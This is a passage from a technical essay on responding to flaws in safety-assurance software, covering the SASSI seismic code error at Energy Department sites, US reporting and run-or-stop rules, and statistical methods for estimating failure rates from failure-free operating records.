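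In 2010 analysts at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that the two methods could give very different results. With links only at the boundary, the soil inside the model can move in ways the real ground does not, and it resonates. In one of the department's test problems, a block 50 feet square and 24 feet deep in soft soil had a natural frequency of 16.9 Hz. The methods' results began to diverge at about 15 Hz, and the subtraction method's results were badly wrong at 16.6 Hz.

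The error could raise or lower the calculated shaking. The department found that the error generally occurred only when the structure was embedded, the foundation was wide and shallow, and the response was near or above the soil block's natural frequency. It expected less effect in the western United States, where the earthquake motions that engineers assume have little energy at high frequencies. In the east, the error could affect decisions about which equipment would survive.

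The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, wrote to the department on 8 April 2011. *DOE Rejects Firm Radiation Release Limit For Its Sites* (Lobsenz) quotes the board's concern about "unrealistic seismic responses" and quality assurance for the software. The board asked for a report within 45 days, and the department requested 45 more, according to the department's list of its correspondence with the board. At Los Alamos, the department's site office gave the laboratory three weeks to list its uses of SASSI and the versions involved (Broderick and Davis, 2011, *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending April 22, 2011*).

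On 29 July, the department replied with seven actions, including a questionnaire for the affected projects, a warning notice, new test problems and guidance for users. None of these actions stopped a facility. The notice the Department of Energy (2011) sent in August pointed users to advice on reviewing past analyses but did not require them to report back.

Two facts supported a milder response than in 1979. The error affected only some frequencies, and some of the projects were still in design, so engineers could correct the calculations for those projects before they began operating. But the seven actions did not include an estimate of how well the operating facilities would withstand an earthquake in the meantime. Bulletin 79-07 had required such an estimate within ten days.

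In August 2015 the Department of Energy (2015) told the board that the test problems were complete and that it had addressed all the board's concerns. But it had not really repaired the subtraction method. The tests did not cover that method, and the department cautioned users against it. Users who still needed it because the direct method was too slow or their model was too large first had to check it against the direct method on essentially the same problem.

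At least one consequence outlasted the closure. A 2007 study had found that earthquakes could shake Nevada's Device Assembly Facility, which stores plutonium, much harder than its designers had assumed. Because of the problems with SASSI, contractors never finished analyzing how the building would respond, according to a safety board report quoted in SRS Watch's *The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board raises concerns about a seismic hazard* (2019). Leone's *DNFSB Stands By Claim That Nevada Plutonium Storage Spot is At Risk* reports that the board's chairman complained that the facility was still operating without accounting for the greater hazard. The department maintained that the plutonium was safe.

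A search of past results would have missed this problem. When the department surveyed its projects in 2011, Los Alamos said that it had not used SASSI's results in any such analysis of the facility. An operator tracing a flaw should therefore also ask which analyses are unfinished because of it.

### Who has to report a flaw

An operator can trace a flaw only after hearing about it. For US civilian reactors, the main duty to report flaws comes from the NRC's regulation 10 CFR Part 21. It applies to plant owners and to firms that supply safety-related parts or services, including design and analysis. A firm that finds a departure from specification normally has 60 days to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If the firm needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report. If the departure could create such a hazard, the firm must notify the NRC within two days after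 a responsible officer learns of it and follow up in writing within 30 days.

The developer of a stress code often cannot judge the hazard because it does not know which pipes its customers modelled. Under Part 21, it then has five working days to tell those customers, who must judge the hazard themselves. The rule does not cover software sold as an ordinary commercial product until someone qualifies it for safety use, and whoever qualifies it then has the duty to report.

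Aviation software has a more detailed format. Under EASA's AMC 20-189, a manufacturer seeking approval summarizes every open problem report. Each entry gives the affected items, the conditions under which the problem occurs and any known links to other problems, in language that the affected firms can understand. These entries give an engineer much of the information needed for the first two steps of a trace.

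A supplier may not know how serious a problem with its equipment will be in a particular aircraft, so it should give the highest grade to any problem that could be serious in some installations. It may rely on a safeguard that another firm controls only after confirming it with that firm. Manufacturers may use a different method if it is equally safe. Under the guidance, each organisation should also share problem reports across its own products, but this would not alert a competing aircraft maker that uses the same test tool.

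### Where tracing breaks down

Proprietary code can stall the search at the first step. The NRC could require reactor owners to hand over program listings, but the Energy Department owned no version of SASSI, and several firms held their own modified versions. When the safety board asked about a root cause analysis, the department replied that the code's owners would probably have to inspect their source code. It considered this impractical, partly because of the cost. Instead, the department ran example problems until it could identify where the results became unreliable.

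Poor version records make the second step harder. In December 2011 the Department of Energy (2011) sent the board its findings on ten projects, with a family tree of the SASSI versions they had used. Some of the links in the tree are guesses, and one release is dated "circa xxxx". Los Alamos had obtained the source code for that release by hiring an engineer from the firm that developed it. For two projects, the reviewers could not tell whether the contractors' quality controls had worked, because the replies lacked detail.

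Searching by a tool's name or descent can also miss affected versions. In July the department had described the flaw as common to all versions derived from one release, SASSI2000. But the branch used at Los Alamos came from an older release, to which an engineer had added the subtraction method separately. A site that checked only for descendants of SASSI2000 would have missed the Los Alamos branch.

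A second tool can also be useless as a check if it shares its origins with the first. WESTDYN, the Westinghouse code, was based on ADLPIPE, the Arthur D. Little code with the same fault. If Westinghouse had tested one against the other, the results could have matched perfectly and both been wrong. AI developers who share evaluation tools run the same risk.

Programs developed separately can also share an error. As far as NRC staff knew, different firms had written SHOCK 2, DAPS and PIPDYN 2 independently, yet all three contained the faulty summation. The staff suggested that the error spread because engineers in a small field discussed their methods with one another. In 1979 the NRC was still willing to accept codes for structures other than piping if they matched a similar program written by someone else. It also accepted agreement with published experiments, which is better evidence because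 a measured load does not depend on the programmer's assumptions.

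## Decide whether to run or stop while the concern is checked

Tracing a flaw takes weeks even when it goes well, as it did with the NUPIPE defect, so somebody has to decide whether to keep the system running in the meantime.

US nuclear regulators have opposite defaults for this decision. At the Department of Energy's weapons sites and laboratories, the contractor running a facility must make it safe before studying the problem. At power reactors, which the NRC regulates, the owner may presume that equipment still works until there is evidence that the problem has actually affected it.

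### The Energy Department's default: make the facility safe first

The department's rule is in a regulation called 10 CFR 830. It applies when a contractor "discovers or is made aware of" a potential inadequacy in a facility's documented safety analysis, the department's version of a safety case. The contractor then has four duties, which FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process* reproduces:

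1. Put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one, until someone has evaluated the situation.
2. Notify the department.
3. Determine whether the problem is an "unreviewed safety question", meaning one that the department has to rule on, and promptly report the answer.
4. Submit the evaluation before lifting any restrictions.

These duties have no deadlines, but the Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) recommends some. Although the guide is optional, each contractor must write its own procedure, get the department's approval for it and follow it.

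| Step | What the contractor does | Recommended limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Confirms that the analysis may be inadequate | 7 calendar days |
| Declare | Makes the facility safe and notifies the department | Immediately for safety, with notice to follow |
| Determine significance | Answers six set questions | 7 calendar days |
| Evaluate | Explains why the facility is safe with its restrictions, or without them | 30 calendar days if the department has to rule, otherwise none |
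| Justify continued operation | Asks to keep running under temporary controls | Ends within 12 months |

A faulty assurance tool falls under this process because the guide lists calculation errors and improper models among the triggers. The contractor only has to show that the analysis might be wrong. During the investigation, it should not delay a declaration to work out how serious the error is. If the problem is obvious, it should make the declaration immediately.

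The contractor chooses what counts as a safe condition. It might stop work in one room, post a fire watch or put the whole facility into a mode where the hazard is absent. The department does not have to approve these restrictions, though it can demand others.

The six questions are whether the problem could raise the probability or consequences of an accident or of a malfunction of important equipment, or create a new type of accident or malfunction. To answer them, the contractor treats the flaw as if it were a proposed change. Suppose a code error made the analysis overstate the strength of a pipe support. The contractor asks whether it would have needed permission to install the weaker support on purpose. If so, the department has to rule on the problem. The need for a ruling does not mean the facility is unsafe, as the Department of Energy noted in an earlier edition of the guide, *Administrative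 Changes to DOE G 424.1-1B* (2013).

A contractor can use a justification for continued operation when a problem will take more than about a month to resolve and the facility has a strong reason to keep working. The contractor describes the hazards and temporary controls, explains why the work has to go on, and states what event will end the arrangement. The analysis can be simpler than a full safety analysis if it is conservative. The contractor may not use a justification to start something new, or to get around a refusal.

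The Department of Energy sets no comparable deadline for its own officials, who must approve each justification. The 2016 standard for their review calls only for it to be timely. *Facility Safety* (2026), a department order reissued in August, still requires officials to use that standard.

One faulty code can undermine dozens of analyses at once. If many concerns arise together, under the guide the contractor may shut down as a precaution or, if there is no imminent hazard, agree with the department on the order in which to address them. Another provision is a possible loophole. A contractor upgrading its analysis with a new tool does not have to declare a potential inadequacy just because the results change. It must do so once it becomes apparent that the old analysis may be inadequate, but it could be slow to notice this if it regards a corrected code as merely a newer one.

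### The NRC's default: presume that the equipment works

A power reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be able to do its job while the plant runs. If the plant doesn't meet one of these requirements, the owner must shut the reactor down or take a remedial step the specifications permit, according to the NRC's *Operability Guidance*. After someone finds a tool flaw, the choice to run or stop therefore depends largely on whether the affected equipment still counts as operable, which the senior reactor operator on shift decides.

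The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual chapter for the agency's inspectors, presumes that equipment the operator has declared operable remains operable unless there is information to the contrary. A question or concern is not enough to end this presumption, which lapses only when it becomes apparent that a problem has a "substantive (i.e. non-trivial) functional impact", or would have one in an accident. An inspector who disagrees with the operator's determination needs credible technical evidence that the operator has not already considered.

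The plant may still be able to run after the presumption lapses, but the owner then has to supply a further basis for believing that the equipment will work, such as a new analysis, a test, operating experience or engineering judgement. The standard, which the NRC calls reasonable assurance and some owners call reasonable expectation, requires a high degree of confidence but not certainty. The NRC recognises no third category for equipment whose condition is unknown, so a doubtful pipe counts as operable until the operator declares it inoperable. The agency sets no number of days for the decision but says the owner should make it without undue delay. In 2026 the NRC still listed the 2019 chapter as current.

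Under the chapter, whoever assesses the equipment must assume that the accident it protects against will happen. An owner therefore cannot argue that a pipe is operable because strong earthquakes are rare.

| | Energy Department | NRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers action | The analysis may be inadequate | A problem has, or would have, a real effect on the equipment |
| Default in the meantime | Restrict | Run |
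| Burden of proof | On the contractor, to show that lifting restrictions is safe | First on whoever doubts the equipment, then on the owner |
| Who decides first | The contractor | The senior reactor operator on shift |

The two defaults would have led to different responses to the PIPESTRESS error. Under the Energy Department's rule, discovering the error would have been enough to trigger restrictions, because the analysis might not have covered the worst case. Under the NRC's present guidance, the owners could probably have kept their plants running until recalculations showed overstressed pipes, which is close to what the NRC allowed at the time.

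Presuming that equipment works makes sense for a pump that operators start every month, because those tests are evidence that it works and don't depend on any stress code. The NRC cites periodic testing as support for its approach. But nobody can periodically test a pipe support in an earthquake. If a calculation was the only reason to believe that the support would hold, there is no basis for presuming so once the calculation fails. The Energy Department's default is therefore better for claims that rest on the faulty tool alone. Where a claim has other support, the NRC's default avoids stopping a plant over an error that may not matter.

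### How an informal stage defeats a strict rule

The Energy Department's rule has been less strict in practice than on paper. Restrictions normally begin when the contractor declares a potential inadequacy, so a contractor can delay them by putting off the declaration.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Complex-Wide Implementation of the Potential Inadequacy of the Safety Analysis Process* (2020) measured the delays at four sites between 2016 and 2020. The guide then in force recommended investigating within "hours or days but not weeks" and had no seven-day limits. The table gives the average time in days for each stage and the longest time a site took to make a declaration.

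| Site | Investigate | Determine significance | Submit evaluation | Longest investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36 | 44 |
| Pantex | 7.4 | 8.1 | 41.7 | 60 |
| Savannah River | 2.6 | 5.2 | 49 | Within the site's own limit |
| Y-12 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 33 | 109 |

Los Alamos allowed itself 15 days to investigate, and most of its cases ended between the thirteenth and the fifteenth, which suggests that the deadline determined how long they took more than the difficulty of the problem did. Evaluations were due within about a month when the department had to rule, but some took far longer. One at Savannah River took 330 days and one at Pantex took 224. A late evaluation is less worrying than a late declaration, though, because restrictions should already be in place by the time of the evaluation.

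The sites' own time limits also bore little relation to their hazards. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico, gave itself only three business days to investigate. Its safety analysis contains no accident that, even without safeguards, would expose the public to more than the department's guideline dose of 25 rem. Pantex and Los Alamos, where the worst accidents could far exceed that dose, gave themselves much longer. The repository's managers said they chose a short limit to protect the waste shipment schedule, not for safety reasons.

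These figures leave out any time before the clock started. On 11 June 2018, the board's staff told Los Alamos of concerns about the dose conversion factors for one form of plutonium. Analysts use these factors to convert an amount of inhaled material into a radiation dose, so a wrong factor affects every accident calculation that uses it, much as a faulty code would. Laboratory staff held several internal meetings and opened a formal investigation on 18 July, 37 days after hearing of the concerns. They declared a potential inadequacy on 15 August, and restrictions began that day, 65 days after the board's staff had raised the concerns.

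The formal investigation took 28 of those days, well over the laboratory's 15-day limit. Even if the laboratory had been subject to the present seven-day limit and had met it, restrictions would not have started until day 44, because no limit applied to the 37 days of meetings.

Other sites also began counting late. Savannah River counted from when an employee signed the description on a form. It recorded one declaration as taking zero days, though someone had discovered the problem about nine days earlier. Pantex, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, generally waited for formal notice from the laboratories that design them. The board's staff saw cases in which people at Pantex knew of a concern but work continued until the notice arrived.

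The board's staff regarded these informal stages as contrary to the regulation, which applies as soon as a contractor "is made aware" of a potential inadequacy. The 2022 guide only partly fixes this. It advises contractors to act once there is credible reason to doubt the analysis, but lets them put off the formal determination while the information is unconfirmed. A contractor can therefore delay the determination by continuing to call the information unconfirmed.

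There is a good argument for checking a concern before restricting work. Los Alamos opened 80 investigations in almost three years but declared only 20 potential inadequacies, so restricting work at the start of every investigation would have caused many unnecessary interruptions. But the burden might have been bearable. The laboratory opened about 27 investigations a year, lasting 13.9 days on average, so on average about one restriction would have been in force across the whole site at any time. That is only a rough guide to the burden, since a restriction on one room and a halt to all plutonium work would count the same.

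An operator can make the informal stage much less harmful by counting time from the day anyone first raises the concern, including a supplier, an inspector or a junior engineer. At Beaver Valley, the count would have started with Duquesne's first telephone call, 19 weeks before the NRC found the cause. The operator can also impose mildly disruptive restrictions on that first day and keep the more disruptive ones for a formal declaration. The current guide allows temporary controls during an investigation but does not require them.

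### Changes to the Energy Department's process since 2020

The department amended the regulation a few months after the board's review. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) presented the changes as a way to make operations more efficient. Previously, a problem counted as an unreviewed safety question if it could reduce a margin of safety. The current definition omits that test, which was the natural one for stress codes because a non-conservative error reduces the margin of every part it affects, often without taking any of them past its limit. The contractor must now ask whether the smaller margin could make a failure more likely. It often could, but the contractor has more room to argue otherwise.

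The 2022 guide added the limits of seven days for the investigation and seven for the determination. The board wanted binding requirements rather than advice, and in June 2022 the department agreed to put some in a new order. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2024) called the draft a major improvement, though it objected to some provisions on other subjects. But in March 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote that progress on the order had "slowed to a halt" over the past year, and that the department had not answered a letter from the previous August urging it to continue. A list the board keeps still gave the order's issue date as "TBD" in February.

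Two other changes make it harder for people outside a site to learn of a tool flaw. In December 2024 the department removed the safety software requirements from its quality assurance order and stopped requiring the use of an industry standard for quality assurance at nuclear facilities. The board warned that the changes could make safety controls less reliable and give the department's field offices more to oversee.

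The department also changed its reporting requirements in October 2017. Until then, contractors had to enter each declaration in a reporting system that headquarters and independent overseers could read. After the department dropped that requirement, most sites just told its local representative. The 2022 guide recommends also giving written notice to a more senior nuclear safety official. But in August 2026 the department revised 46 of its directives and cancelled four. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) described this as an update of outdated and duplicative requirements. In a letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to investigate, complaining that the rewrite eliminated standardized reporting of occurrences and injuries. Contractors must still notify the department of a potential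 inadequacy, because the four duties are in a regulation, which the department cannot change by rewriting directives.

### Ordering a stop before the facts are settled

Both defaults leave the first decision to whoever runs the facility. A regulator that does not trust this decision needs the power to stop the system without waiting for proof.

Under 10 CFR 2.202, the owner of a plant can normally ask for a hearing before an NRC order takes effect. The NRC can make an order effective immediately, as it did in March 1979, if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that the owner broke the rules wilfully.

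An owner can still demand a hearing afterwards. Under a provision the NRC added in 1992, the owner can also ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect, arguing that the order is based on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error instead of "adequate evidence". The NRC has explained adequate evidence as reliable information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe both the charges and the need for the order. This standard is far lower than proof that a pipe would break. The owner has to obey the order while the request is pending, and even if the presiding officer agrees with the owner, the order stays in force until the commissioners have ruled.

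A program listing that shows loads cancelling is solid evidence that the analysis is wrong. Such a tool flaw can meet this standard only if the NRC also explains why the plant cannot run during the days or weeks of reanalysis. Denton did this in 1979 by arguing that one earthquake could defeat several protections.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft or part and considers the same condition likely in others of that design. It usually publishes a proposal first and invites comments. If the danger calls for immediate action, the FAA can skip the proposal and comments for good cause and send an emergency directive straight to owners and operators, who must comply once they receive it. They can propose another way to achieve the same level of safety. They can also ask a federal appeals court to review the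 directive, normally within 60 days, but asking for a review does not suspend it.

The requirement for an unsafe condition is hard to apply to flaws in assurance tools, because a faulty test rig is not evidence that any part is weak. The FAA would probably have to base its case on what the part does and how large the test error could be.

The FAA also has a broader power to issue orders when its head believes that a safety emergency requires immediate action. It used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the model's second fatal crash in less than five months. The day before, European regulators had suspended flights, while the FAA's acting head had said that the agency's review gave no basis for a grounding. The FAA changed its position when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two accidents might share a cause. The regulators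 had much of the same evidence, but the Europeans acted as a precaution while the FAA waited for evidence of a defect. The FAA hesitated even though two crashes are much stronger grounds for stopping than a fault in a tool.

### When stopping is not the safe state

When the United States grounded the 737 MAX, aircraft already in the air flew on to their destinations. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and an emergency landing at an unfamiliar airport has its own dangers. If the doubt is about a structural calculation, it is usually sensible to let aircraft finish their current flights before grounding them.

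A patient on a ventilator may have no safe way to stop using it. In June 2021 Philips recalled several kinds of breathing machine because foam inside them could break down and be inhaled. It told people who used the machines for sleep apnoea to stop and consult a doctor. But it told patients on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop or change their treatment until they had consulted one, because they could have died without the machine.

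The Energy Department's rule requires a "safe condition" rather than a halt, so it allows work to continue when stopping would leave a hazard in place. At Area G, a waste site at Los Alamos, the contractor declared 24 potential inadequacies from January 2020 onwards, and the department approved six justifications for continued operation, according to the Exchange Monitor. The permitted work included draining liquid from waste containers and venting four others that might have held flammable gas. Stopping all work would have left any such gas in the containers. The contractor added 49 new controls, most of them rules for staff rather than equipment, and the safety board's staff judged the arrangement adequate until a new safety analysis was ready.

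Operators should define the safe state for each phase of use before anyone finds a flaw, because there may be no time to do so afterwards. An airline can stop dispatching an aircraft type, and a hospital can stop putting new patients on a suspect ventilator model while it finds other ventilators for patients already connected. Both measures expose fewer people to the possible flaw without interrupting a flight or a patient's ventilation.

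Deadlines for the evaluation need adjusting too. The Energy Department recommends no time limit once a facility is in a mode where the hazard is absent, since waiting then adds no risk from the flaw. Systems with no such mode need the shortest deadlines, because the people who depend on them remain exposed to the flaw until the evaluation ends.

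## Estimate the risk without the faulty result

Whether or not the system keeps running during the evaluation, somebody has to estimate its risk without the faulty tool's output. Other evidence is usually available, but it seldom supports a risk estimate as low as the tool's, and some of it is irrelevant to the danger the tool was supposed to rule out.

### The evidence that remains

A reanalysis with a corrected or independent tool is the best replacement because it assesses the same thing as the faulty result, but it is slow. Engineers can get an early indication by redoing a few of the worst cases first, as Stone & Webster did for Beaver Valley over a weekend in 1979. Such a sample can reveal a problem, but if the error affects only some parts, the sample can clear only the parts it includes.

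Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence than it looks, even if they share no code. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two programs gets a tenth of the hard cases wrong and all the easy ones right. Each program is then wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000. Because all the errors fall among the hard cases, both are wrong in one case in 1,000.

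A hand calculation is quicker, and engineers can make it deliberately pessimistic. In the earlier PIPESTRESS example, the absolute sum was 18, so a support that can carry 20 is strong enough however the two loads combine. A support that can carry only 15 fails this check but may still be adequate, since the square-root method gave 12.8. A pessimistic hand calculation can therefore show that a part is strong enough, but not that it is too weak. It also depends on the two separate loads being right, which was a reasonable assumption in 1979 because the known error was only in how the code combined them.

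A safety margin covers a tool error if engineers know how large the error could be. If the tool calculates that a part carries half the load at which it would fail, and cannot have understated that load by more than a third, the true load is at most 75% of the failure load. The error in PIPESTRESS had no such limit for a single part, because two nearly equal loads could cancel almost completely. Margins also allow for weak material, corrosion and careless construction, so an engineer who uses the whole margin to excuse a tool error leaves nothing for these.

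Margins are much less useful for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a margin depends on an identifiable stress and on behaviour that changes smoothly with that stress. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that looks almost the same.

A physical test is strong evidence if the test load did not come from the faulty code, because engineers can see whether a real specimen breaks. But they usually test only a few specimens, and the part in service may differ from them, as many of the pipe supports in 1979 differed from their drawings.

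Engineers may also point to a developer's good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record is weak evidence on its own. For someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, n successes in n projects justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

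### What failure-free operation can show

Operators nearly always have a record of past operation, and it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and that one hour's result does not affect the next. The probability of n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). To find the 95% upper limit on the rate, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

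λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Ten million hours without a failure therefore support an upper limit of 3 failures per 10 million hours, and no lower. The hours can come from many copies of the system, as long as the copies are alike and people use them in similar ways. The same rule works for counted trials, so if 30 specimens all pass a test, the upper limit on the chance of failure is about 10%.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have produced such a clean record at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Calculating that probability requires first stating how likely each possible failure rate was before the record began.

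Zhao and colleagues use driverless cars as their example. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, their developer would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death, the distance at which 3/n equals that rate. Strigini (2021) equates this to 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour.

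Aircraft software must meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still need about 114 years to see a single failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

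Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer should give the system a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. To give it a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after the same test, the observer would need to have given it nearly that chance before the test (46% in one of their examples).

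So a clean record can rule out a gross defect, but it cannot replace an analysis that supported a very low failure rate. Many faults are too rare to show up in the record. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. One response is to limit the reliability that anyone may claim for software. They report that under UK nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to have a separate backup.

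### A worked example

An operator can combine a clean record with other evidence by using Bayes' theorem, which shows how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a system is either sound, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour (0.1 failures per 10 million hours), or weak, with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour (100 failures per 10 million hours).

Before anyone finds the tool flaw, engineers are 99% sure that the system is sound. A sound system would fail 0.1 times per 10 million hours, and a weak one 100 times. The mean rate is therefore 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.1 failures per 10 million hours. When the engineers learn of the flaw, they trust their analysis less and lower their confidence to 80%. The mean rises to about 20, roughly 18 times as high, although they have learned nothing bad about the system itself. Nearly all of this mean comes from the 20% chance that the system is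 weak.

The operator then finds records of 300,000 failure-free hours that nobody has yet taken into account. A sound system would have a 99.7% chance of such a record (e^(−0.003)), and a weak one a 5% chance (e^(−3)). The probability that the system is weak becomes:

(0.20 × 0.050) / (0.20 × 0.050 + 0.80 × 0.997) ≈ 1.2%

The mean falls to about 1.3 failures per 10 million hours, close to where it was before the flaw. The record alone does not justify such a low figure, because 300,000 hours support an upper limit of 100 failures per 10 million hours by the 3/n rule. The estimate also depends on the engineers' 80% belief that the system is sound. The table gives the results for other starting beliefs.

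| Belief that the system is weak, before the record | Mean rate before the record | Belief that it is weak, after the record | Mean rate after the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.1 | 0.26% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 20 | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 4.8% | 4.9 |

*Rates are failures per 10 million hours.*

Engineers who start at 50% end with a mean about 13 times as high as those who start at 5%. The record has lowered everyone's estimate, but the engineers still disagree. If competent engineers could reasonably differ by that much, the operator should report both figures.

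The estimate also depends on the failure rate assumed for a weak system. If that rate is 10 failures per 10 million hours instead of 100, a weak system has a 74% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure. The probability that the system is weak then falls only from 20% to 16%, and the mean rate ends at about 1.7 failures per 10 million hours. This mean is higher than the one for the more severe weakness because the failure-free record is much weaker evidence against a mild weakness.

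The calculation also counts the record twice if the engineers already took it into account when they chose 80%. This is an easy mistake because people who have run a system for years without trouble tend to think well of it. The operator can avoid double counting by asking engineers who have not seen the record for the starting belief.

### Replacing a full set of beliefs with a worst case

A critic could fairly call the starting beliefs in this example arbitrary. Nobody has good grounds for saying that a system fails at one of exactly two rates, and a smooth curve over all possible rates would be just as hard to defend. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that addresses this objection, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence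 can justify, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is no higher than some figure. Many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer once the operating record is included.

In the worked example, suppose the engineers will say only that they are 80% sure the rate is at most 0.1 failures per 10 million hours. The worst case assigns the remaining 20% probability to a rate of about 36. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure within 300,000 hours, and a much lower one would add little to the mean. The worst-case mean is 2.9, a little over twice the earlier figure of 1.3. It would be 0.73 if the engineers were 95% sure, and 9.4 if they were 50% sure.

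The method can require more or less evidence than the 3/n rule, depending on the developer's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a developer is 90% sure, before any road testing, that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. It needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of the rule's 275 million, to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A developer that is only 10% sure needs 476 million. Neither developer can use the record to support a claim that its cars are more than 100 times safer, however far they drive, because its prior belief gives no basis for one.

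*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from the probability that a system has no dangerous faults. To be 95% sure that the system will run without a mishap for as long again as it already has, an assessor must have been 82% sure at the outset that it had no such faults. To be 95% sure of running 100 times as long, the assessor must have started at about 95%, so the record of safe operation has added almost nothing. In this version of the method, a single mishap destroys all the confidence the assessor has built up.

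Conservative Bayesian inference simplifies the starting beliefs, but somebody still has to choose the 80%. After a tool flaw, people will dispute this number because much of the evidence for it may have come from the tool. The method still makes the dispute clearer, since the engineers have to defend one figure instead of a whole curve.

Its results are also conservative only for the question asked, because different questions have different worst cases (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). An operator who has calculated the worst-case mean rate cannot reuse the same beliefs to find the worst-case chance of getting through next year. The conservative method can also require much more testing. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands.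 If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free trials are enough. The conservative method, which uses only part of that starting belief, requires 46,861.

The calculations so far assume that failures occur independently, and taking the worst case over starting beliefs gives no protection if that assumption is wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show what can happen if failures cluster. In the extreme case, every later demand has the same outcome as the first. If such a system's overall chance of failure on a demand is 10%, it has a 90% chance of a perfect record over any number of demands. An assessor who assumed independence would become more confident in the system with every success, even though successes after the first add no evidence.

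Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to allow for doubt about whether outcomes are independent. It finds that when the other evidence is weak, a growing run of successes can lower an assessor's conservative confidence. A system that fails rarely but independently should have failed at some point in a very long run, so a perfect record is better explained by a system whose failures cluster.

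Poor records can also distort the estimate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real hazard. If the log shows that the monitor failed but not how, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. If the faulty tool decided what counted as a failure, the operator also has to discard the record of failure-free operation.

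### What operating history cannot cover

The n in 3/n should count only operation that tested the claim in doubt. By March 1979 the five reactors had run for years without an earthquake breaking their pipes, but no earthquake as strong as the one they were designed to withstand had struck them. So n was zero for the claim that the pipes would survive such an earthquake, and the rule sets no upper limit on the risk. The mild earthquake near Maine Yankee that April added very little evidence.

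Engineers can still estimate such a risk by multiplying the chance that a dangerous event occurs by the chance that the equipment fails when it does. Suppose the design earthquake has a one-in-1,000 chance of striking a plant each year. If a tool flaw lowers confidence that a pipe would survive it from 99% to 85%, as in the earlier example, the yearly chance that the earthquake breaks the pipe rises from 1 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. Ten years without an earthquake at the plant would barely change either probability. Seismologists can improve the first estimate by studying centuries of earthquakes across a whole region, but only a new calculation or a physical test can improve the second.

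A record without incidents is even less useful for estimating the risk from attackers. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker looks for the weakest point and, after finding it, can use it again and again. The failures therefore cluster, as in Salako and Zhao's extreme case. The operator also rarely knows how many people have tried to break in. Five years without a break-in may be due to good defences or to a lack of interest, and news of a flaw in a security test could attract attackers. Paying skilled people to attack the system provides better evidence because the operator knows how hard they tried, though they may still miss flaws that others would find.

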